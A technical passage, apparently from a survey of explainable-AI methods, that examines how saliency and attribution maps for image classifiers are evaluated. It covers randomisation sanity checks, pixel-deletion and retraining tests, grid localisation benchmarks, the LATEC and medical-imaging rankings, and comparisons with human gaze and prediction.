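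Subtracting another class's map shows the remaining difference between the two maps but does not restore what the upper layers contributed. In the two-unit example, a starting vector of (1, −1) shrinks to (0.004, −0.004) after eight layers. Rescaling makes the result visible, but every other starting vector whose entries sum to zero gives the same picture, apart from sign and brightness.

### Which methods escape

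Plain gradients avoid this convergence because they pass through negative weights as well as positive ones. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and LRP with the proportional rule also avoid it. Grad-CAM goes back only as far as the last convolutional layer, and methods such as LIME have no backward pass that could converge.

DeepLIFT was the only modified backward rule to pass. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets them mix at each linear layer, where positive relevance in the layer below comes from positive relevance through positive weights and from negative relevance through negative weights. When Sixt, Granz and Landgraf removed this mixing, each stream became a chain of non-negative matrices and the method converged like the others.

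A few negative entries aren't enough to prevent convergence. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.4 \\ -0.1 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

also conserves relevance, and the difference between its columns still shrinks by 30% with each further layer. This fits what happened with the alpha-beta rule, which converged at the common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ it converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier.

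Using different rules for different layers partly helps. If the fully connected layers of VGG-16 use the proportional rule and the convolutional layers use the alpha-beta rule, randomising the top layers changes the map. But it mainly changes the brightness of each region, while the fine detail stays the same. In a ResNet-50, even the regional brightness converges, because the last feature maps are only 7 by 7 and a few 3 by 3 convolutions spread relevance across their full area.

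The experiments did not include relative attributing propagation (RAP). It may well converge, because its shares are also all non-negative before the equal subtraction, but this is a guess based on the formula.

In January 2026, Zimmermann and Loho randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 as one check on their split networks. Their SplitLRP method propagates relevance through non-negative weights only, and its map at a late layer changed more than its maps at earlier layers. The theorem would lead one to expect this, since relevance passes through more matrices to reach an early layer.

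### How noise passes the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomisation. Several of them developed LRP, so they had a stake in the question. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, they compared this ranking with one from a test that blurs the regions a map marks most strongly. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did poorly under randomisation, but they were clearly better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding regions whose blurring lowered the prediction.

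Part of the gap comes from the similarity measures. If two patches $A$ and $B$ have the same mean, the SSIM between them reduces to

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + C}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + C},$$

where $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.02 and $C$ is 0.001. If the patches have a covariance of 0.01, the SSIM is 0.51. If they are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the SSIM drops to 0.02. A "heatmap" of fresh random numbers would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove that rank correlation and squared distance have the same weakness.

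When Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their test, they found that the similarity between a gradient map and pure noise was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. Gradients in deep networks fluctuate a lot, so some of the change in a gradient map after randomisation is probably just one noisy pattern replacing another. The test still shows that the map depends on the weights, but it can't show that the map explains them better than a steadier map would. Binder and colleagues accept the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect.

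*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and LRP by making the classes compete for pixels and setting some pixels to zero. This small change is enough for both methods to pass. But randomising the network presumably changes which pixels each class wins, and this alone would make the map look different.

### Repaired tests and recent results

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) keeps the principle of the test but changes the measurement. The Smooth test averages over noisy copies of the input to reduce the effect of random fluctuations in the maps. The Efficient test randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs neither a similarity measure nor an order of layers. A method that produces pure noise from the start should score close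 to zero, because its maps can hardly become more complex. However, a map that moved from one compact patch to another would also score close to zero, although it had changed completely. The workshop version, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023), reports that both variants were more reliable than the original.

Newer papers use different versions of the randomisation test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after, so a method that produced pure noise would again score highest.

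Two other results from 2026 show how much depends on the similarity measure. In *Playing the network backward*, LIME and a related method, KernelSHAP, kept a HOG correlation of about 0.86 on VGG-16 and a vision transformer with fully random weights, even though the rank correlation was low. Both methods first divide the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour whose edges come from the image. *qZACH-ViT* tests a transformer for medical images that produces its own heatmaps. After full randomisation, the new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old ones, but the 10% of patches with the highest values overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

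Two maps can have a high cosine similarity even if they peak in different places. For example, (1.2, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1.2) peak at opposite ends, but their cosine similarity is 0.99. The similarity of 0.99 for converging backward rules would therefore be weak evidence on its own, but it is convincing together with the nearly identical maps for random classes.

### Strong activations under random weights

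The other part of Binder and colleagues' reply is directly relevant to saliency bias. They argue that randomising the network from the top down does not change the activations in the lower layers, and that strong activations tend to keep a large influence on later layers.

Take the dog unit with an activation of 8 and the cat unit with an activation of 1, and draw their weights at random from the same normal distribution around zero. If the dog unit's contribution is positive, the probability that the cat unit's contribution is larger is

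$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan 8 \approx 4\%.$$

Even ten cat units of activation 1 have only a 12% probability of a larger total than the one dog unit. Binder and colleagues prove the general formula for a single unit with random weights. For whole networks they rely on examples and on measured activations, which also gave low probabilities. When they kept VGG-16 up to its twelfth layer and randomised the rest, LRP maps still marked a face, a hat and the outline of a fish, and left a lake and grass blank. Some of this similarity could come from the LRP rules themselves, but if the lower layers don't respond to the lake, no classifier on top of them can use it.

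Skip connections preserve even more of the signal by letting much of it bypass a randomised layer. Randomising one late convolution of a ResNet-34 left the 1,000 class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that hardly changes is correct in that case.

A map with a strong saliency bias would tend to fail the top-down test, but so might an accurate contribution map of a network whose scores depend on its strongest activations. The $z^+$ rule would fail even without the bias. Passing doesn't rule out the bias either, since Grad-CAM passes even though it multiplies by the activations. Binder and colleagues suggest that randomising from the bottom up could be more informative, because it removes the strong activations.

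Comparing maps for different classes from the same intact network addresses the question more directly. The proportional rule and the $z^+$ rule both favour inputs with larger activations, but only the $z^+$ maps were nearly identical across classes. Strong activations alone therefore did not make the maps insensitive to class in this comparison. The decisive difference is that the $z^+$ rule drops negative contributions. It is less certain how much the proportional rule's maps differ between classes, because they contain gradient noise, which lowers the SSIM between any two maps.

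## Measuring whether the marked pixels matter to the prediction

A heatmap can change with the network's weights, as the randomisation tests require, and still rank the pixels badly by their importance to the prediction. The most direct check is to alter the highest-ranked pixels and see how the network's output changes. But the tester has to choose replacement values for those pixels, and this choice alone can reverse how the attribution methods rank against each other.

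### Deleting and restoring pixels

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, the early comparison of relevance maps with sensitivity maps, set the pattern for such tests. Its procedure takes the 9 by 9 patch with the highest total in the heatmap, overwrites it with random values, records the class score and moves on to the next patch. If $x^{(k)}$ is the photograph after $k$ patches, the result after $L$ steps is

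$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(S_c(x^{(0)}) - S_c(x^{(k)})\Big),$$

averaged over many photographs. Suppose the score starts at 10. One map's ranking brings it down to 4, 3 and 2 in three steps, and another map's ranking brings it down to 9, 8 and 2. Both end at the same score, but the results are 5.25 and 2.75, because one map put the decisive patch first and the other put it last. By this measure, relevance propagation beat both the sensitivity maps and the deconvnet.

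Most later papers pair deletion with insertion, which starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Both tests average the class probability as the pixels change, so a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion. A map can do well on one test and badly on the other. If either ear is enough for a network to recognise a dog, a map that marks only the left ear does well on insertion, because restoring that ear brings the probability back, but badly on deletion, because the right ear keeps the probability up.

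A more serious problem is that the network never saw photographs with holes during training, so its output may fall because the image is damaged and not because evidence is missing. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) included a version of integrated gradients that follows random paths, as a lower bound for the other methods. In the supplement's results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this random-path version had the worst insertion score of eleven methods (0.149) and Grad-CAM had the best (0.630). On deletion, where lower is better, Grad-CAM had the worst score (0.165) and the random-path version scored about half that (0.082).

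Random paths probably score better than Grad-CAM because removing scattered pixels does more damage than removing one patch, as with Nam and Lee's photograph of a guenon, rather than because the paths find the evidence better. If so, a plain deletion test favours speckled maps whether or not the speckles are in the right places.

### Retraining the network or repairing the image

In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to account for the damage done by removing pixels. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trained a new network on the altered training images. The altered test images therefore resemble the new network's training data. If its accuracy is still high, the removed pixels held little information that the remaining pixels lacked. Several popular methods, including plain gradients, guided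 backpropagation and integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking. Only versions that averaged the squared gradients, or took the variance of the gradients, over noisy copies of the image did clearly better.

However, ROAR measures how much information the pixels held about the label, not how much the original network used them. A network might recognise dogs by their heads alone, for example. A correct map marks the head, so ROAR removes the heads and trains a new network. The new network learns to recognise dogs by their bodies and does nearly as well, so the correct map gets a bad result. Wei and colleagues' erasing experiment had relied on this ability of a retrained classifier to find another part of the object.

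The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map marks the strokes of a handwritten 7, removing them leaves a grey 7, which the retrained network can still recognise. The accuracy then stays high even though the map was right.

ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong, Leemann and colleagues introduced in 2022, is meant to prevent this leak. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, counting directly adjacent pixels twice as much as diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. This hides the outline of the removed area well enough to test the original network without retraining it, which saves nearly all of the computation.

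ROAD tends to favour maps with solid patches, the opposite of plain deletion's bias, because of how it fills in removed pixels. It restores a single missing pixel in a patch of sky to almost its old value, so removing scattered pixels changes little. Pixels in the middle of a large hole have no intact neighbours, so ROAD fills them with a smooth blur.

### Pointing at the object and covering it

Other tests don't alter the photograph. The pointing game needs no threshold, but it uses only the map's highest value. That value counts as a hit if it lands on the object, usually with a tolerance of 15 pixels. The game is also easy to pass when the object fills much of the picture. In Zimmermann and Loho's test, a random map scored 45.8%.

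Mask overlap compares everything the map marks above a threshold with a hand-drawn outline. Consider again the network that uses only the dog's head. Four regions of equal size make up the dog, and the whole score of 8 comes from the head. Here are two maps that both add up to 8:

| | Compact map | Spread map |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 8 | 1.9 |
| Chest | 0 | 2.3 |
| Legs | 0 | 1.9 |
| Tail | 0 | 1.9 |
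| Overlap with the outline of the dog | 25% | 100% |
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Score after erasing the top region | 0 | 8 |

The compact map describes the network correctly, while the spread map is wrong about three quarters of the score. Yet the spread map gets full marks on overlap, and both maps do equally well in the pointing game and satisfy conservation. Only erasing a region reveals the difference. Overlap is still the right measure for someone who wants to cut the dog out of the image.

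### Grids with cells the classifier can't use

None of these tests has a known correct answer. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele made part of the answer known in advance by putting four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and altering the classifier so that only one photograph could affect a given score.

They began with an existing test, the grid pointing game. Each photograph shows a different class, and the network is at least 99% confident about each one on its own. The map for one class gets the score

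$$L = \frac{\text{positive values inside that photograph's cell}}{\text{positive values in the whole grid}}.$$

A perfectly placed map gets 1, and a uniform map gets ¼. A correct map can lose points, however, because the network processes the whole grid and features in one cell may raise the score for the class shown in another.

The altered version, DiFull, removes this possibility by processing each photograph separately in the convolutional layers and giving each cell its own classification head, which pools only that cell's feature maps. A pixel in another cell can't influence the score, so any value it receives is an error. The researchers also placed photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. A method that marks everything typical of the class, wherever it appears, will mark both, even though only one can affect the score.

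Rao and colleagues corrected a second source of unfairness. People normally apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, so it has to explain only the layers between there and the score, while pixel-level methods have the much harder task of explaining the whole network. The researchers therefore ran every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer of a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, making 2,000 maps per method in each setting.

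| Method | Ordinary grid | Disconnected cells |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Poor at the input, about as good as Grad-CAM at the last layer | Nearly perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Poor at early layers, good at the last | Marks both copies of the repeated class |
| Occlusion (covering one patch at a time) | Improves toward the last layer | Good, slightly worse at later layers |
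| RISE (averaging over random masks) | Poor at every layer | Poor at every layer |

At the input, positive values from the gradient methods were nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. Grad-CAM did far better when each method was applied at its usual layer, but its lead over integrated gradients and gradient times input almost disappeared when all three were applied at the same layer. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from having less of the network to explain.

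Grad-CAM fails on disconnected cells because of the averaging error that Draelos and Carin identified. If the two copies of the class activate a channel equally strongly and the other cells don't activate it at all, Grad-CAM puts half of its total attribution in a cell that isn't connected to the score. LayerCAM avoids this error because it doesn't average.

The gradient methods got nearly perfect results, but they could hardly fail, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Guided backpropagation passed too, although its maps barely depend on the class. The paper's list of methods doesn't include relevance propagation or DeepLIFT, but both should also pass, because they send values back only along existing connections. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the test identifies impossible values outside the cell but doesn't measure how well a method ranks the pixels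 inside it.

### Adding up contributions over a region

Their most useful finding for contribution maps is probably that simply blurring the finished maps improves them. They blurred the maps of integrated gradients and gradient times input by replacing each value with a weighted average of the values around it. With a large enough blur, integrated gradients at the input of VGG-11 localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though it explained the entire network. The two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same grids, and the rank correlation between their localisation scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80.

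A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the right cell contains four pixel contributions and a wrong cell contains four others:

| | Pixel contributions | Positive values only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cell | 5, −4, 3, −3 | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong cell | 4, −4, 2, −2 | 6 | 0 |

The localisation score counts only positive values, so the right cell gets 8/14, or 57%. If we first add up the contributions in each cell, the errors cancel and the right cell gets 100%, which can't be seen when single pixels are displayed. Squared gradients are never negative, so adding them up couldn't cancel errors.

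Blurring the gradient times input maps helped on VGG-11 but not on ResNet-18, and it stopped helping on VGG-11 when the network included batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues explain that normalisation centres the activations around zero, which makes the sign of each contribution nearly random and moves the evidence into the bias terms. Gradient times input ignores those terms. Integrated gradients includes their effect, and blurring improved it on both networks.

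### Seventeen methods and twenty measures

Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), compared 17 methods on 20 measures in the LATEC benchmark. Eleven measures concern faithfulness, six robustness (how little the map changes under small changes to the input), and three complexity (how few pixels the map relies on). For ordinary images, the researchers used ImageNet, satellite photographs and retinal scans, with two convolutional networks and one vision transformer. They combined the results for all networks and datasets and ranked the methods separately on each measure.

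These are ranks out of 17, where 1 is best:

| Method | Faithfulness, mean | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Robustness, mean | Complexity, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| Gradient × input | 7.1 | 8 | 5 | 15 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
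| Guided backpropagation | 7.6 | 10 | 8 | 17 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 11 | 12 | 4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Plain gradient | 10.7 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 14.5 | 14.3 |

The top five methods on deletion all compute contributions. On ROAD, the same five rank between 7th and 15th, while Grad-CAM rises from 12th to 4th. The related methods Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ rank 3rd and 5th. We would expect this shift if plain deletion favours scattered pixels and ROAD favours solid patches, though the benchmark doesn't rule out other causes.

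Guided backpropagation ranked first on two faithfulness measures, 16th on another and last on ROAD. A researcher who used only one or two of these measures could recommend it or reject it, depending on which they chose. Its mean rank is slightly better than Grad-CAM's, although it largely ignores which class the user wants to explain.

For each combination of network and dataset, Klein and colleagues also tested whether the measures agreed on a method's rank more than random rankings would. On faithfulness, the spread of ranks was significantly smaller than chance in every case for Expected Gradients and in 56% of cases for Grad-CAM, but in only 33% for integrated gradients and 22% for LRP. The three complexity measures nearly always agreed, but this isn't reassuring, because they all treat every pixel separately and so score one smooth patch as more complex than a few isolated dots. Klein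 and colleagues doubt that people would judge complexity this way.

LRP has the best possible complexity rank and one of the worst faithfulness ranks. Klein and colleagues attribute both to LRP assigning relevance to a very small set of pixels, which leaves out important ones. LRP is the best-known method that conserves the score when dividing it among pixels, yet it produced the most concentrated maps in this benchmark. This casts some doubt on the claim that such a division recovers the broad evidence that gradient methods miss.

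However, the low rank applies only to the forms of LRP that the benchmark tested. It used the epsilon and gamma rules on convolutional networks and, on the transformer, a rule that keeps only positive contributions. According to Klein and colleagues, that rule doesn't preserve conservation on the transformer. They also note that the choice of rules changes how many pixels get relevance, as the tuning experiments in *EVO-LRP* showed. LRP did come first on one faithfulness measure, sufficiency, which tests whether images with similar maps get the same prediction.

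### Three networks and ten kinds of medical image

The benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, from the 2026 XAI4CV workshop, tested eleven methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, using a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT), and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. It used six measures: insertion, deletion, infidelity, sensitivity to small input changes, and two versions of a test that gradually restores a blurred image and records how much information this takes. It did not include LRP or DeepLIFT.

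Here are the average ranks for ImageNet and for the CT scans, where lower is better:

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CT | ViT, ImageNet | ViT, CT | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2.67 | 7.78 | 2.17 | 4.00 | 6.17 | 4.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.50 | 6.06 | 6.67 | 6.17 | 5.67 | 6.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 5.78 | 4.50 | 7.33 | 2.83 | 7.56 |
| Occlusion | 4.00 | 6.67 | 6.17 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 4.44 |
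| Plain gradient | 8.50 | 4.83 | 7.00 | 5.44 | 5.83 | 4.50 |

With the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM fell from first place on photographs to last on CT scans, while the plain gradient rose from next-to-last place to a tie for first. Integrated gradients stayed in the middle. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that a method chosen for one network or type of image should be checked before it is used on another.

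The exact ranks are less reliable than this general conclusion. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the benchmark's supplement gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 4.50, not 2.67, and the individual scores confirm 4.50. Guided backpropagation then comes first, with 3.83. The two blur-based measures also have identical values to three decimals for every method on ImageNet, although one is meant to measure confidence and the other correctness. Grad-CAM is best on both, so the same result counts twice in its favour. Counting it once would worsen Grad-CAM's average rank to 5.20.

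On two of the medical datasets, both blur-based measures are 0.500 for every method because the ResNet-50 put nearly all the test images in one class. The supplement marks both measures as failed on these datasets.

It is also uncertain why CLIP and the ViT differ. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the difference to training, saying that both networks have the same architecture and use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. But the supplement lists an ImageNet ViT with patches of 16 by 16, and patch size may well affect a heatmap.

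Even stability depends on how one measures it. On the ResNet-50, SmoothGrad had the highest sensitivity of any method, at 0.773 against 0.477 for the plain gradient (lower is better). *Playing the network backward* had found instead that averaging halved the map's maximum sensitivity.

### Where the conserving methods stand

On these tests, the differences among conserving methods are larger than any consistent difference between them and the rest. DeepSHAP and Kernel SHAP both divide the difference between the score and a reference among the inputs, so this shared property can't explain why their mean faithfulness ranks in LATEC are as far apart as 4.8 and 14.3. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which don't conserve the score, rank between them.

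The choice of baseline is a more likely explanation for the differences in faithfulness. Averaging over many baselines improved the mean faithfulness rank of integrated gradients from 7.5 to 5.9 (as Expected Gradients) and that of DeepLIFT from 7.5 to 4.8 (as DeepSHAP). Both methods conserve the difference in output from the baseline with or without averaging, so conservation can't explain the improvement.

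Multiplying the gradient by the input seems to help on many of the measures. Gradient times input has a better mean faithfulness rank than the plain gradient (7.1 against 10.7). It is seven places ahead on insertion and four on deletion, but two places behind on ROAD. The plain gradient is clearly better on robustness, with a mean rank of 5.5 against 9.8. Conserved contributions do best on plain deletion, do worse than coarse patches on ROAD, and match Grad-CAM on grids when both explain the same layer.

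### Searching for the best score

A newer group of methods skips the backward pass and searches for the regions that matter to the prediction. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* describes one called TRACE, which begins by dividing the photograph into 64 regions. It then draws many random masks that each keep a fixed number of regions, runs the network on every masked image and retains the masks that give the class the highest probability. Regions that appear often in these masks are more likely to be chosen in the next round. A greedy search then ranks all the regions by adding the remaining ones in order of how much each raises the probability.

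These methods lead on insertion by a wide margin, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The search chooses regions by the network's output on a partly restored image, which is also what insertion measures, so these methods directly optimise for the test.

A mask can improve on insertion while getting worse on deletion. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* reports that starting the greedy search from TRACE's mask raised insertion on a ResNet-101 from 0.8407 to 0.8478 on correctly classified photographs, but worsened deletion from 0.1301 to 0.1420. The search found regions that were slightly better at restoring the prediction, but removing them did less harm. This would be expected if an image showed two ears and either one was enough for the prediction.

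The search identifies which few regions are sufficient for the prediction, using real outputs of the network. But ranking the regions took about 3,700 runs of the network for each of these photographs, whereas a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. The search also doesn't divide up the score, so it can't show how much each region contributed to it in the complete photograph.

### Agreement with human eyes and annotations

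When the network's own responses give such mixed results, another option is to compare heatmaps with where people look. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* for bird photographs, chest X-rays and faces showing emotions, treating recordings of people's gaze as ground truth. The networks were trained only to classify, without the gaze recordings.

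They report that maps of convolutional networks were more diffuse and correlated well with human gaze on general images, while maps of vision transformers picked out small patches. But they used Grad-CAM and two similar methods for the convolutional networks and a form of LRP for the transformers. Even on the same network, Grad-CAM produces smooth patches and LRP produces fine detail, so part of the difference may come from the methods.

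A third type of network, Vision Mamba, produced maps that covered almost the same area as the gaze but had practically no correlation with it. Two distributions can overlap heavily without being correlated. Suppose people divide their gaze over four regions as 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%, and the map's values for those regions are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The two distributions overlap by 90%, but their correlation is zero.

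Gaze data record what a person needed to see to identify a seabird, but the network may rely on the water around it. In that case, a map that marks the beak matches the gaze data but hides the network's mistake, which is often what the user wanted to find. A close match may occur because the network works like a person or because the method marks whatever people find striking, and the gaze data can't distinguish between these explanations.

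Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, use human annotations one step further back, to validate a deletion measure. They rank the pixels, remove the lowest $k$ per cent in one copy of each image and the remaining, highest-ranked pixels in another, and compare the network's performance $P$:

$$\mathrm{EPC} = \frac{k}{100} \times \frac{P_{\text{lowest removed}} - P_{\text{highest removed}}}{P_{\text{original}}}.$$

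If a network is 75% accurate on the original images, 60% accurate without the lowest 80% of pixels and 30% accurate without the highest 20%, the coefficient is $0.8 \times (0.6 - 0.3)/0.75 = 0.32$. The first factor is larger for maps that need only a few pixels. Integrated gradients did best overall in the experiments, which also covered tables and text.

They then report that methods with higher scores agree better with regions people had marked in ImageNet photographs. This suggests that the measure picks out maps people find sensible, but it isn't further evidence that those maps are faithful, since Draelos and Carin's crowd workers tended to prefer Grad-CAM's incorrect maps. The only evidence of faithfulness comes from removing pixels.

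### Whether maps help people predict a network

A more demanding test with human subjects is to have them predict the network's answers instead of judging its heatmaps. Colin, Fel and colleagues did this in 2021 with 1,150 participants, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. The participants studied photographs together with the network's answers, and most also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the network's answers for new photographs without heatmaps. If a method helps people understand the network, those who saw its heatmaps should predict better than a control group that didn't.

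The maps helped in two of three tasks. In one, a network separated huskies from wolves largely by the background, and the maps revealed this. In another, a network sorted leaves by features that non-experts didn't know. In the third, which used two easily confused ImageNet classes, none of the methods gave a significant advantage. The usual faithfulness scores also poorly predicted which methods were useful to people.

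The difference between the tasks makes sense, because someone who repeatedly sees the map mark snow can learn the rule "snow means wolf" and apply it to a new photograph. But if the map always marks the face for both animals, it doesn't show which facial detail makes the network choose one over the other, even if the map is perfectly faithful.
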